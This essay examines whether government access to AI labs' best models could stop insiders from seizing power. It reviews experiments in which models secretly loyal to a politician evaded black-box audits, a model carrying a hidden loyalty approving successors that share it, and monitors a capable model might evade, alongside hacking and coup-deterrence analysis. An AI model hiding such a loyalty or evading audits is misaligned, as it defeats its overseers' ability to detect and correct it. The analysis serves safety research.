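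In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested loyalties directly by adapting small open models to encourage violent or otherwise harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician when a user showed certain extreme views. With everyone else, the models behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that should have brought it out. Auditors who could only converse with the models then tried five techniques, with different amounts of prior knowledge.

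| What the auditors knew | Share of attempts that found the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The circumstances in which this loyalty appears | 0% |
| Whom this model serves | 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model |

An automated auditor did little better. It couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones unless Lamerton and Roger told it both whom the model served and when. Each figure in the table comes from only 30 attempts, so the difference between 10% and 17% is too small to be meaningful, but the zeros are consistent across every technique and model.

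Unlike these auditors, officials worried about a lab's insiders already have a list of suspects, perhaps the chief executive and a few colleagues, so they needn't consider every politician and foreign government. But they wouldn't know what circumstances to test. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying combinations of possible principals and circumstances, and comparing the results with those for people the model has no reason to favour. With five suspects, 2,000 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 200,000 conversations, which a government could afford. False alarms would be a bigger problem, since Lamerton and Roger found that ordinary models also give answers that look loyal when the prompts are extreme. If 1% of the 10,000 combinations produced a false alarm, investigators would have 100 false leads to follow, along with at most a few real ones.

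These loyalties were also narrow, which probably made them hard to find. A model that looked for ways to help its principal in every conversation would give auditors more chances to notice the loyalty. It would also have to be more capable, and so might be better at recognising an audit. Nobody has built a model with such a broad loyalty for auditors to practise on, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

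Sheshadri and colleagues tried a wider range of hidden behaviours. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours that it wouldn't admit to, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model many times and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and 58% with the best additional tool. On the models that were hardest to audit, its average success rate across all the tools was about 22%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger investigator would probably do better. However, ten guesses is generous, and a real auditor must consider many more than 14 behaviours.

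One of their findings seems to conflict with the experiment by Marks and colleagues. The tools that looked inside the models did worse than the best tools that only prompted them, which suggests that having the weights is less useful than it sounds. The two results fit together if the successful human teams were helped by the training data, which Sheshadri and colleagues' agent didn't have. Another explanation is that people are better than a small model at interpreting what they see inside a network. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent sometimes had the evidence and still guessed wrong.

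### Three ways to make the model easier to trust

*Access to training data and code* has the best support from experiments. Lamerton and Roger had another AI read 100 random samples of some of their models' training data and rate how worrying each one was. When one in eight samples was tainted, five of the seven that got the worst rating were tainted. When about one in 32 was tainted, one of the three that got the worst rating was. One tainted sample is enough to start an investigation, and the auditors got much less than that by talking to the models.

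A careful insider would not leave evidence in as much as 3% of the data. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of various sizes a backdoor, and random samples from a huge dataset would almost certainly miss 250 documents. Auditors would have to read everything, which only AI could do. The agenda for secret loyalties adds that harmful training data can look innocent, so reading it may not be enough. The lab also supplies the records, so it could leave something out. Banerjee and Aarne want auditable records of which data developers used and where it came from, which would make later omissions harder. The surest way to check that the records are complete would be to retrain the model from them, which would cost roughly as much as the original training.

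Davidson and colleagues expect labs to cite safety, national security or intellectual property as reasons to refuse such access, and training methods are among a lab's most valuable secrets. But auditors could work inside the lab without taking copies away, like the evaluators Amodei has proposed. If the government trusted the auditors' report, it would not need to see the data itself.

*Cross-checks with models from other labs* work because an executive at one company is unlikely to have corrupted a competitor's model too. The position paper's authors recommend that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their testing tools from a different source than the systems they test. In the earlier example, the agency could have a second lab's model go through the same 10,000 payments. Say that this model is weaker and has only a 20% chance of recognising each of the 12 that belong to the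 plot. If the chances are independent, it will flag at least one with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹² ≈ 0.93.

Even a mediocre second model therefore makes it risky to hide things by leaving them out. But the chances of catching each payment wouldn't be independent, because the plotters might have disguised all 12 the same way, and one trick could fool the weaker model every time. The plotters could also use their better model to test their disguises against the weaker one before paying anyone.

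Cross-checks fail when one lab is far ahead, which is when the government would need them most. A weaker model can often confirm a software flaw that a stronger one has identified, but it may not find a flaw that the stronger one hid. Davidson and colleagues also mention that a lab with a large lead in hacking might make its rivals' models secretly loyal to itself, though they describe this as risky to attempt. If it succeeded, it would defeat the purpose of having several suppliers.

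Auditors would do best if they were as capable as the lab. Davidson and colleagues fear that auditors will miss secret loyalties because their AI is generally weaker than the lab's. Giving them the lab's best model is the obvious answer, but that model may itself be secretly loyal. If it is loyal to the chief executive, it can overlook the evidence in its own training data and in its successor's.

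A government that lets each approved model audit the next one gives up most of the protection that repeated independent audits would bring. Suppose an independent audit has a 40% chance of catching a secret loyalty, and the loyalty passes through five generations of models. If independent auditors examine every generation, and each audit is a fresh chance, the loyalty escapes them all with a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If they examine only the first generation, and each approved model audits the next, the loyalty escapes with a probability of 60%, because a model with the secret loyalty will approve a successor that shares it. The 40% is invented, and real audits would share blind spots, so the true advantage of repeated independent audits would be smaller.

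Some safeguards don't require trusting the model. *Spilling the Beans* proposes training models to report their own hidden objectives, which requires neither the original training data nor access to the model's internal workings. An agency allowed to train its copy of a suspected lab's model could try this. Officials could also monitor a model at work and block suspicious actions, which might limit a disloyal model to subtle and minor harm. But a capable model might evade the monitor, or a plotter might compromise it.

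### Parity needs an audit, and an audit needs parity

The argument is circular, because the government needs AI about as good as the lab's to audit the lab's models, and it needs an audit before it can trust that AI. Without an audit, it may be taking advice from the plotters' own model. If it audits with weaker AI that it already trusts, it may approve a model with a hidden loyalty, and it won't have AI as good as the lab's during the audit.

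Officials can avoid this circularity if they have another source they can trust enough. They could rely on a rival lab's model of similar strength, on people who watched the training, or on an older model trained before anyone could plant a sophisticated loyalty. Each of these will be harder to find later. If progress speeds up, one lab may pull away from its rivals, fewer people will watch the training, and older models will fall further behind the models they have to check.

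So it matters a lot whether the government gets access before a lab automates its research. If Banerjee and Aarne were right that models in mid-2026 couldn't yet scheme for an attacker, auditors who started with those models would have less to fear from the models themselves. They could then use each audited model, alongside one from another lab, to examine its successor while the difference between generations was still small. A government that first asks for access after the research is automated would have to take its first model on trust.

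## Matching what insiders can do

Even if a government gets a lab's best model in time and has checked it well enough to rely on it, it still has to stop the plot. Premise 5 is that having equal AI lets the government do so, or at least doesn't favour the plotters. Whether this holds depends on what the plotters try. Davidson and colleagues describe three routes that a lab insider could take without first getting a hidden loyalty into the army's systems: hacking the army's machines, building a force in secret, and using AI for political strategy and persuasion.

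### Hacking military systems

Hacking could lead to a coup only if armies relied heavily on autonomous machines, and Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that they didn't yet. Once they do, plotters would try to seize some machines and disable others. They might be able to break into hundreds of different systems at once, because the systems may share weaknesses. If one lab's AI is much better than any other at designing weapons, most contractors will use it, and an AI that designs in a hurry may reuse the same software everywhere. A few flaws could then give plotters access to most of the force. A tampered model could also leave such flaws on purpose, and inspectors who would catch a hidden loyalty might miss a subtle bug.

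A government with the same model can search the machines' software for the flaws that insiders would find, test what it finds on real hardware, and fix the flaws before the machines enter service. It also has defences that need no AI, such as buying from several suppliers. Davidson and colleagues recommend a remote off-switch that people control and that follows simple fixed rules, so that nobody has to trust a neural network to obey it.

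Having a model as good as the insiders' helps the government much less once an attack has begun. Plotters who control a machine can patch the flaw they used to get in, and if the government finds the flaw after that, it is too late. If the flaw is in the hardware, the model also can't replace thousands of machines already in the field.

### A secret build-up of force

Building a private army today takes many people a long time, and someone would notice. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could do it faster and without all those people, by designing weapons and running the factories that make them. They think a chief executive who tried to build an army directly would take a bigger risk than one who first built a large civilian industry and converted it to military production when challenged, as in the case of a company that outgrows the state.

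Officials with the same model could ask it what a given set of factories and materials could produce, so inspectors would know what to look for. They could also design defences in advance, though someone would still have to build them. But a plotter needs only one weapon that works, and the government would have to guess which one the plotter will choose. If there were twenty plausible designs and the government could afford to build defences against five, the plotter could pick one of the other fifteen.

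The government's best protection against this route is that it already has an army and the plotter doesn't. Factories also need land, power and deliveries, which officials can see without AI. Davidson and colleagues want oversight to depend on what a factory could make, regardless of its stated purpose, so a plant that could quickly switch from making delivery drones to armed ones would be inspected. Enforcing that rule depends more on legal powers and inspectors than on a good AI model.

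### Strategy and persuasion

A plotter might need little force. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and coups often succeed because people believe they are certain to succeed. Someone with a large lead in hacking could break into the army's communications, or into an AI adviser that most officers use, and send all of them a false message at once that the coup had already succeeded. A model as capable as the plotter's would help the government protect those channels and detect false messages, though a few phone calls between officers who know one another might help as much.

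In the slower version of a power grab, insiders use AI to choose allies, find legal loopholes and win elections for a friendly candidate. Davidson and colleagues are unsure how much better AI will be than people at these tasks. They note that adding more thinkers seems to help less in strategy than in technical research. If so, a government running fewer copies of the model than the lab would be at less of a disadvantage in strategy.

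Officials can't properly use an AI model's advice in every way that insiders can. Suppose a lab's executive is funding candidates across the country on the advice of a highly capable AI model. A security agency that used the same model to defeat those candidates would be interfering in an election. Other parties, journalists and campaigners can legitimately oppose the candidates, but giving the government equal access to the model doesn't help them. An agency could still use its model to look for crimes, such as hidden payments.

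### When equal models favour the defender

Hacking is the route where equal capability should matter most, and it's the only one with evidence from real cases. Suppose attackers and defenders have the same model and put the same effort into searching a piece of software, so that each finds a given flaw after the same amount of searching. Let h be the defenders' head start, W the time attackers need to turn the flaw into a working attack, F the time defenders need to write a fix and I the time they need to install it everywhere. The defenders finish first if

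h + W > F + I.

If a fix takes two weeks to write and a month to install, and an attack takes a day to prepare, defenders need the model more than 43 days before attackers get it. If both get it on the same day, the attackers have about six weeks to use the flaw. An agency that can write a fix in one day and install it in two needs a head start of just over two days. So a government can make up for late access by fixing things faster, but only up to a point.

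Conditions favour the defender in the longer run. Defenders can search software for flaws before anyone uses it, which leaves little for attackers with the same model to find. They can also disconnect a machine or guard it with people, and if attackers compromise one system, a large army still has others. This advantage lasts until a better model finds flaws that the old one missed. Whoever uses that model first has a head start, so the date of access matters a lot for hacking.

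Attackers have the advantage of surprise, and they can get in through a single system that the defenders forgot. If a government has 5,000 systems and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being secure, the chance that all of them are secure is under 1%. To carry out a coup, however, plotters need to control many machines or the few that matter, and breaking into a payroll server gives them neither. Plotters also don't have to follow procedure. Defenders must check that a fix doesn't break anything else, and an agency may need a contract, a signature or a warrant before it can touch the system.

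A quick fix can do little against attackers who already know about a flaw. In 2026, cPanel, which makes software for managing web servers, published a fix for a serious flaw about 28 hours after confirming it. But the head of one hosting company said that attempts to exploit it had begun on 23 February, about 64 days before the public warning, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). That date doesn't fully fit other public accounts. Attackers can also learn from a fix where to look. They were using a flaw in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, about 90 minutes after an emergency fix was released on 17 July, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

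### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders the head start. In April 2026 about 50 organisations got access to Mythos Preview. After a month they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

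These partners mostly searched their own code and had staff who could fix it. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and progress there was much slower.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
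| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software, some without a full check | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a fix. Anthropic says this is partly because many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also says the volunteer maintainers were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. The number of people who could check reports and write fixes limited how many flaws got fixed, so a better model would have made the queue longer.

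In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) distrusts these figures, finding it strange that almost nothing had a fix and objecting that Anthropic withheld the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he's right, a government could defend itself with an older or a rival model, and parity would matter less. The Firefox comparison suggests that Mythos is better, but it involves different versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The evidence about attacks is stronger. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. Mythos may therefore have had a bigger lead in carrying out attacks than in finding the flaws they start from.

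Glasswing gave its partners a lead over outsiders. In June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The partners had no lead over Anthropic's own staff, who had started using Mythos about six weeks before them, so h in the inequality above was about minus 42 days. If a fix took two weeks to write and a month to install, a plotter on the staff would have had about twelve weeks before it was in place. No one suggests that anybody at Anthropic used the time this way. To protect against its own insiders, a lab would have to let defenders use a new model while most of its staff waited, which Glasswing didn't require.

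### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had a head start, lost part of it, and mostly fared well. PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. On 21 October, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a server without a password (PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). The flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

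An outside audit found signs of one of the PHP flaws in 2024, long before AI was involved, but nobody then knew how to exploit it, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The fix stalled for months because the security team made decisions by consensus and feared that any fix would break other software, and the few developers who understood the code had other work. Then researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help build working attacks. Alarm spread in August 2026, and the developers privately gave fixes to the biggest hosting companies before the public release.

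Leaked details forced the developers to publish early, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes a broken embargo, while Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says the embargo largely held and probably saved many servers. Both accounts can be true, because the largest hosts already had the fixes when the details leaked.

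OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the earliest attempts to exploit them to 17 October, four days before the patches came out, and says that mass activity began soon after the release. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many website operators spent release day trying to work out whether they used PHP.

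The worst well-documented attack came on 25 October, four days after the fix became public. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese group found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, narrowed them to 240 that suited its attack, and took full control of 25. Three were in a network affiliated with the US government, where the group then stole login details. The group combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Investigators found signs that it had used Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi, all publicly available. Another intruder used PHP2Shell to take password data from a European government body, and there were signs that AI agents had done some of the work, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning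 Activity* (2026).

So attackers using publicly available AI broke into a government-affiliated network even though defenders had frontier models and, by then, a published fix. The large hosts were warned early enough to install the fix before most attackers knew what it was for. Smaller operators learned of the flaw when everyone else did, and some were attacked before they installed the fix. In November the developers fixed seven more critical flaws, and one of those fixes replaced an October fix that hadn't fully worked, as Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports.

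No wave of mass hacking followed, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Whittaker attributes the outcome partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. PHP is also public software run by millions of owners, whereas an army owns its machines and can order an update, which should make I, the time to install, much shorter. But the attackers got in through firewalls from a large commercial supplier, and governments buy a lot of commercial equipment.

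### From having the model to using it

Premise 3 is that the government can use the model. This takes computing power, skilled people, secure systems, legal authority and a model that will do the job. More of one can't make up for the lack of another. For example, an agency with plenty of computing power but no warrant still can't legally search a private company's network.

*Computing power* determines whether an agency can match insiders on more than small jobs. Davidson and colleagues warn that sharing a model may not remove the danger of a power grab if a few people still control the computing power needed to get the best out of it.

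*Skilled people* have to choose the targets, judge the results and make the fixes. Glasswing ran short of them within a month. In the United States, CISA probably needs them most, but the Trump administration proposed cutting its budget by $700 million for 2027, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Better models may do more of this work, but an agency would still want a person to approve a change to a missile system.

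*Secure systems* matter because the most important code, such as the software of military drones, is secret. An agency can't put that code into a service the lab can read, so it needs to run the model on its own classified computers, which may have far fewer chips than the lab's data centres.

A government needs *legal authority* both to get the model and to use it on the right targets. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that in April no regulator could have demanded Mythos from Anthropic or stopped the company from releasing it. Even with the model, American intelligence agencies would generally need a court order to target Americans' communications, and a lab's executives may well be American.

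*The model's refusals* are the easiest of these problems to solve if the lab cooperates. The Stimson Center notes that when a question to Anthropic's public Fable 5 touched on hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. An agency using the public product for cyber defence might therefore think it was using the lab's best model while getting answers from the older one. A helpful-only version would avoid this, but it would also help a corrupt official, which is one reason to have several people monitor its use.

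### A million copies against twenty thousand

*All the numbers in this example are invented.* A lab runs a million copies of its best model and a government agency runs 20,000 copies of the same one, so the lab has fifty times as many. The table gives the size of each task in copy-hours, where a copy-hour is one copy working for one hour.

| Task | Work needed | Lab | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 2,000 critical government programs for flaws | 200,000 copy-hours | 12 minutes | 10 hours |
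| Write and test fixes for 3,000 flaws | 120,000 copy-hours | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
| Check one day of the lab's own AI use, if checking takes 1% of the effort of the work | 240,000 copy-hours | 14 minutes | 12 hours |
| The same, if checking takes 5% | 1.2 million copy-hours | 72 minutes | 60 hours |
| Match one month of weapons research by the whole lab | 730 million copy-hours | 1 month | 4 years and 2 months |

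The agency can easily keep up with the lab in finding and fixing flaws, even with fewer copies. The lab finishes first, but both finish within a day, and people then take days or weeks to approve and install the fixes. The agency can keep up in checking the lab's activity only if checking takes little compute. If checking takes 5% as much compute as the activity itself, the agency could check only a sample of about 40%, even using all its copies. It can't keep up in open-ended research, because there's no point at which either side has done enough.

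The figures for searching assume that a single search finds everything, which it won't. If each 100 hours spent on a program finds 95% of its remaining flaws, then 150 of 3,000 flaws remain after the agency has searched for ten hours, seven or eight after twenty, and probably none after thirty. Under this assumption, an agency can make up for having few copies by starting a day or two earlier. The assumption is generous to the agency, though, because some flaws may turn up only after a very long chain of reasoning. The agency has to spread its effort over 2,000 programs, so each gets only a few hundred hours. Plotters can put a million copies on one program for a whole day, which is 24 million hours of work, and find a flaw that no short search would reveal.

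The comparison also depends on how many copies plotters can use. Most of a lab's computing power serves customers and research teams, who would notice if it vanished. Plotters who could secretly divert 2% of a million copies would have 20,000, the same as the agency. At 10% they would have five times as many. Checking how the lab uses its chips therefore helps the agency match insiders as well as detect them, because it limits how much computing power they can secretly divert. Checks won't help the agency keep up if the chief executive openly controls most of the chips and has no colleagues left to object.

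### Does the government need equality?

Some readers will think this asks for too much. A government starts with an army, police, courts, tax revenue and the power to cut off a data centre's electricity, and a lab has none of these. The government doesn't need to outthink the insiders at everything. It only needs AI good enough to keep its networks secure, its communications trustworthy and its soldiers properly informed, so that insiders can't take away the advantages it has.

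For now this is mostly right. Human soldiers, who can't be hacked, still do most of what an army does, and the example suggests that an agency with a fiftieth of a lab's copies could do much of the defensive work. This policy would also cost less and be safer, because an agency with enough AI to fix its own systems is less frightening to everyone else than one that can match the lab in designing weapons.

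But in hacking, "enough" may mean nearly equal. If Mozilla's results are typical, a model one or two generations old could miss nine in ten of the flaws the newest one finds. An agency using the older model might search a weapons system, find nothing and declare it secure, when it's secure only against attackers whose models are no better than the agency's. Even this modest goal requires at least some access to the best model, because officials can't tell whether their own AI is good enough without comparing the two.

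The reply also weakens as armies automate. A government's military advantage protects it because soldiers have to agree to change sides. If most of the force is machines, a hacker who gets in can take it over instead of having to defeat it. Every robot the government buys then makes it stronger against a foreign enemy but also gives a successful plotter more to command. An army that kept a substantial force of people, or machines that can't take orders remotely, would need less from its AI.

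Using the government's AI to protect its existing military advantage fails most clearly after a fast run of automated AI research. The speed-up that Davidson considers 40% likely comes from better software alone, and more or better chips would add to it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the AI copies a single lab might run by 2030 would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people, compared with the equivalent of about 20 million full-time workers in research and development worldwide. Nobody knows whether that much thinking would produce weapons that make today's armies obsolete, but if it did, the government would have used its AI to protect an advantage it no longer had.

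The main reason to doubt this is the physical work of turning a design into a prototype, testing it and then making thousands. If factories still take years to build, a lab three years ahead in software could lose to an ordinary army. The danger is greatest if the lab, or a company it controls, already has automated factories when the run begins.

The government might also get little warning. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to become very good at AI research before military research, and then perhaps to improve quickly at military research too. If the government tests models only for weapons design, it could therefore notice the danger after most of the progress has happened. A better warning sign would be a model that can do most of the lab's research, which is already close to what the labs are trying to build.

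Getting the new model at the end of the run might not be enough either, because the insiders would keep any results they had already produced with it, such as a list of flaws or a finished weapon design. The agency would have to rediscover these results with far fewer copies of the model. To avoid this, it would need working access throughout the run, enough reserved computing power to update its defensive work for each new model, and the authority and staff to install fixes as it finds them.

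## Deterring an attempt

A government that can't be sure of defeating a lab's insiders might still deter them from trying if they expect to lose. Deterrence may take less capability than matching the insiders would, because it depends on how they judge their chances. Nobody has studied those judgements among AI executives, so most of the evidence comes from military coups.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

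Suppose an executive treats a power grab as a gamble. It succeeds with probability p and brings a prize worth V. If it fails, the authorities catch the executive with probability d, and the penalty costs C. A failure that nobody notices costs nothing. A calculating executive tries only if

p × V > (1 − p) × d × C.

The numbers in the table are invented. The prize is worth 100 and the penalty is a loss of 50, both compared with the life the executive already has.

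| Situation | Chance of success | Chance of being caught after failing | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does the executive try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parity | 20% | 30% | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Parity only halves the chance of success | 10% | 30% | 10 | 13.5 | No |
| Parity only doubles the chance of being caught | 20% | 60% | 20 | 24 | No |
| Parity does both | 10% | 60% | 10 | 27 | No |

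Fixing flaws early lowers the chance of success, and searching logs, payments and networks raises the chance of catching a failed plotter. In this example, either would be enough to deter an attempt. Solving the inequality for p shows that an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds dC / (V + dC). Doubling the chance of catching a failed plotter raises that threshold from 13% to 23%.

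The result depends heavily on the size of the prize, which could be far larger than in any past coup. Davidson and colleagues think that whoever seized power in the country leading in AI might then control the rest of the world, and could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. If the prize were worth 1,000, a 3% chance of success would justify an attempt even with parity. The people to worry about are the few who value absolute power that highly. Most probably don't, since an executive who is already rich and influential can do most of what they want.

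### Opportunists and true believers

Davidson and colleagues think many potential usurpers may be opportunists, so eliminating easy opportunities might prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could remove the safeguards.

Davidson and colleagues describe a leader who has no thought of a coup until a superintelligent helpful-only model points out that seizing power would best serve the leader's aims and offers a plan with plausible deniability. They propose restricting access to such models. Giving the government access to equally capable models wouldn't stop the leader's model from suggesting a coup, but it would make the plan less likely to work, and a model giving honest advice would have to mention that.

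They have no data on how many would-be usurpers are opportunists, and the history of coups gives only weak support. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a book review in The Strategy Bridge, reports that nearly half of coup attempts succeed. Plotters who ignored the odds would probably do worse. But scholars count only overt attempts, so the data omit plots that leaders abandoned or police broke up early. And if half of attempts fail, many plotters either misjudge their chances or accept bad ones.

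An insider who believes that only seizing power can prevent a catastrophe is much harder to deter. They expect the catastrophe to happen whether they do nothing or try and fail, so preventing it becomes part of the prize. If preventing it is worth 500 on the scale above, the prize rises from 100 to 600. Even with parity, the expected gain is 60 and the expected loss is 27, so the insider tries. Officials would have to reduce the chance of success below about 5% to deter the attempt, and doubling the penalty would raise that threshold only to 9%.

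Parity could even strengthen this insider's motive. If they fear that the government will get advanced AI and misuse it, giving officials the lab's best model makes that catastrophe seem more likely. The only dependable safeguards against such a person are ones that work regardless of what the person believes, such as requiring several people to approve any use of a dangerous model.

### Coups as contests over expectations

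The executive's chance of success depends partly on how likely other people think success is. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Singh rejects two common views of coups, which Orbach (2017) summarises in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. One treats a coup as a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, and the other treats it as a violent election, won by the side with more support.

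Singh argues instead that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted by Good Authority, a political science site. Officers generally want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side. Many officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their own politics had little to do with which side they chose. A plotter therefore has to convince officers that everyone else has already joined, which becomes true if enough of them believe it.

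Coup plotters head for the radio station because a broadcast reaches everybody at once, and each listener knows that the others heard it too. In an interview about the 2019 uprising in Venezuela, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said a tweet doesn't work this way because a commander who reads it doesn't know how many other commanders have seen it.

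The weaker side can win this kind of contest. Orbach writes that during the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were isolated and losing their troops. The plotters called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain that their soldiers would disobey.

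Critics think Singh overstates the importance of messages. Orbach objects that seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that the data leave out coups before 1950. In Japan in 1936, a revolt by junior officers had a real chance until the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* makes a similar point about a 1967 attempt in Ghana, where the plotters controlled the message but failed because loyal mid-level officers arrested them. So officers' existing beliefs limit which messages they will accept.

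### Does parity have to be public?

If the lab's executives, whose company hands over the models, were the only people who mattered, officials could keep parity secret from everyone else.

In Singh's account, however, a plot also depends on people who have never seen the agreement, such as a general deciding whether to leave the barracks or an engineer asked by an executive to switch off a monitoring system. Plotters with a superhuman model would tell these people that resistance was pointless. That claim is less convincing to someone who knows that the government has the same model, and weaker still if they know that their colleagues know it too. A public statement to Congress would therefore deter a plot more than separate classified briefings. Keeping the August 2026 framework secret gives up some of the deterrence that access could provide.

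Officials would only need to make public that named agencies get each lab's best model when its staff do, can use it at scale, and have had an independent body confirm this. They could keep secret what the model can do and which flaws the agencies have used it to find. But they shouldn't exaggerate the agencies' access, because lab executives could expose the claim as false just when the government needed people to believe it.

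Publicity will matter less as armies automate, because robots' behavior won't depend on which side others are joining unless they are designed that way. A plotter who controlled most of the machines would need to persuade far fewer people. The contest would then be more like a battle, and the government would need real capability as well as a reputation for it.

### Rival forces and coup attempts

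The closest historical parallel to parity is counterbalancing, in which a ruler keeps rival armed forces, such as a presidential guard, a militia or a militarised police force, so that none can seize power alone. In an interview with Hamilton College, the political scientist Erica De Bruin said it is crucial that these forces answer to the regime separately from the army. They also need access to the places that plotters would try to capture.

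De Bruin built a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, using more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, as De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, explains. Much earlier work looked only at rulers who had counterbalanced and survived, which can't show whether counterbalancing was what saved them. De Bruin included the failures. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, reports three main results, from the statistics and from sixteen case studies:

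- Coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance.
- Rulers who counterbalance don't face fewer attempts.
- Creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

Of the sixteen coup attempts that De Bruin studied in detail, twelve failed. Counterbalancing helped mainly because members of the rival force resisted, and much less because it made plotting harder to coordinate. Those members had a reason to resist, since a new regime would probably disband their force.

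The last two results cast doubt on the hope that parity will deter an attempt. The inequality implies that if counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, fewer people should attempt them. One explanation for the results is resentment, which may give officers a new reason to act even as success becomes less likely. Plotters may also misjudge their odds. Or the statistics may mislead, because rulers who already fear a coup are more likely to create a new force. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer notes that De Bruin acknowledges she can't rule this out.

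*The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015) finds almost the reverse of De Bruin's results. In data from 1975 to 1999, it finds that dividing the armed forces reduces coup attempts until there are about two equally strong organisations, after which the risk rises again. It finds no such pattern in whether coups succeed. These findings are more encouraging for parity than De Bruin's, because parity would also create two roughly equal rivals.

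Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* found that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became less frequent between 1950 and 2013, but that each ruler's risk of a coup over their whole time in office stayed the same. Plotters there tended to strike just after a change of ruler, or when a long-serving ruler had become a lame duck. Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book, says his own research also left him unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wants to see whether her results on coup success hold when success is measured differently. Different measures might explain some of the disagreement, but the question seems unsettled.

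On balance, the evidence suggests that a rival force makes a coup less likely to succeed, but it is unclear whether it also makes an attempt less likely. Parity could be worth having even if it only defeated attempts, though failed attempts can be bloody. De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. For example, she compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to a civil war.

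### How far the comparison holds

De Bruin limits the findings in her book to traditional military coups in countries where the norm against coups is weaker than in the United States. Unlike a colonel, a chief executive has no troops who are used to obeying orders.

Parity also differs from a rival army in where the counterweight comes from. A ruler recruits a presidential guard separately from the army, so the guard has its own loyalties. Under parity, the government gets its model from the lab it is trying to balance, as if the army had chosen and trained the guard. If the model is secretly loyal to the lab's chief executive, it would help the executive seize power instead of helping the government prevent it.

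Rival forces resist a power grab because their members could lose their jobs. That reason doesn't apply to an AI model, but it does apply to the officials who run the model, the lab's rivals and the army's officers. Parity with the lab's best models would give these people a better tool, but they would have to be determined enough to use it.

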